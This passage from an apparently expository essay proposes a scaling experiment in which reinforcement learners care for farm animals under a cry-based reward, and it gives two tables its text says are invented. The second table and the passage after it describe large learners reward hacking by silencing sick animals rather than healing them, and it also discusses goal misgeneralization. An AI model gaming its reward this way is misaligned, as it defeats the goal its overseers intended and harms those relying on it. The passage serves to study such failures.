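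The experiment would have four steps:

1. Train learners with 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters on the same farms, with ten copies of each size that start from different random numbers. Keep the reward program unchanged.
2. Adjust the training using only the reward. Nobody looks at the animals' health until training ends, because people who supervise a superhuman system might have no equivalent record.
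3. Train comparison learners of each size directly on the animals' health. If they succeed where the others fail, the failure isn't due to a lack of ability.
4. Move every learner to new farms, which have sedatives that quiet sick animals and soundproof pens that block their cries. Measure reward and health before the learners have any chance to adapt, and again after they have continued to learn from the same reward.

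The next two tables contain invented numbers for the first measurement on the new farms. Reward is a percentage of the maximum, and health is the percentage of animals that are healthy. This result would support the precedent of the brain:

| Parameters | Reward, familiar farms | Health, familiar farms | Reward, new farms | Health, new farms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 52 | 50 | 41 | 40 |
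| 10 million | 66 | 65 | 55 | 54 |
| 100 million | 78 | 77 | 69 | 68 |
| 1 billion | 87 | 86 | 80 | 79 |
| 10 billion | 93 | 92 | 88 | 87 |

The next result, also invented, would count against it:

| Parameters | Reward, familiar farms | Health, familiar farms | Reward, new farms | Health, new farms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 52 | 50 | 41 | 40 |
| 10 million | 66 | 64 | 55 | 51 |
| 100 million | 79 | 75 | 70 | 58 |
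| 1 billion | 89 | 80 | 84 | 47 |
| 10 billion | 96 | 71 | 93 | 22 |

In the second table, the largest learners have learned to keep the animals quiet without keeping them healthy. Researchers who stopped at 100 million parameters would have seen health improve with every increase in size, even on the new farms. Their only warning would have been a widening gap between reward and health.

A different failure would be low reward and low health on the new farms, even though the comparison learners did well there. The learner would then be pursuing something other than the reward, such as staying near the barn where the animals used to be. This is a failure of inner alignment, also called *goal misgeneralization*. Byrnes gives the example of a person whose learned values lead him to refuse an addictive drug because he doesn't want to become addicted, even though his innate circuits would reward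 him for taking it.

The researchers could then repeat the test with each of the four features added to the reward. To add channels, for example, they could let the program sense body temperature as well as cries. They would need one version that sends the two signals separately and another that adds them together, because any improvement might come from the temperature data rather than from keeping the signals separate. They could also start some learners from a pretrained language model and others from random weights, to see how much the result depends on knowledge acquired before the first reward.

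Even a result like the one in the first table would apply only to this kind of task and the sizes tested. Ten copies of each size would also miss most rare failures. If researchers ran 300 independent copies and saw no disasters, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.
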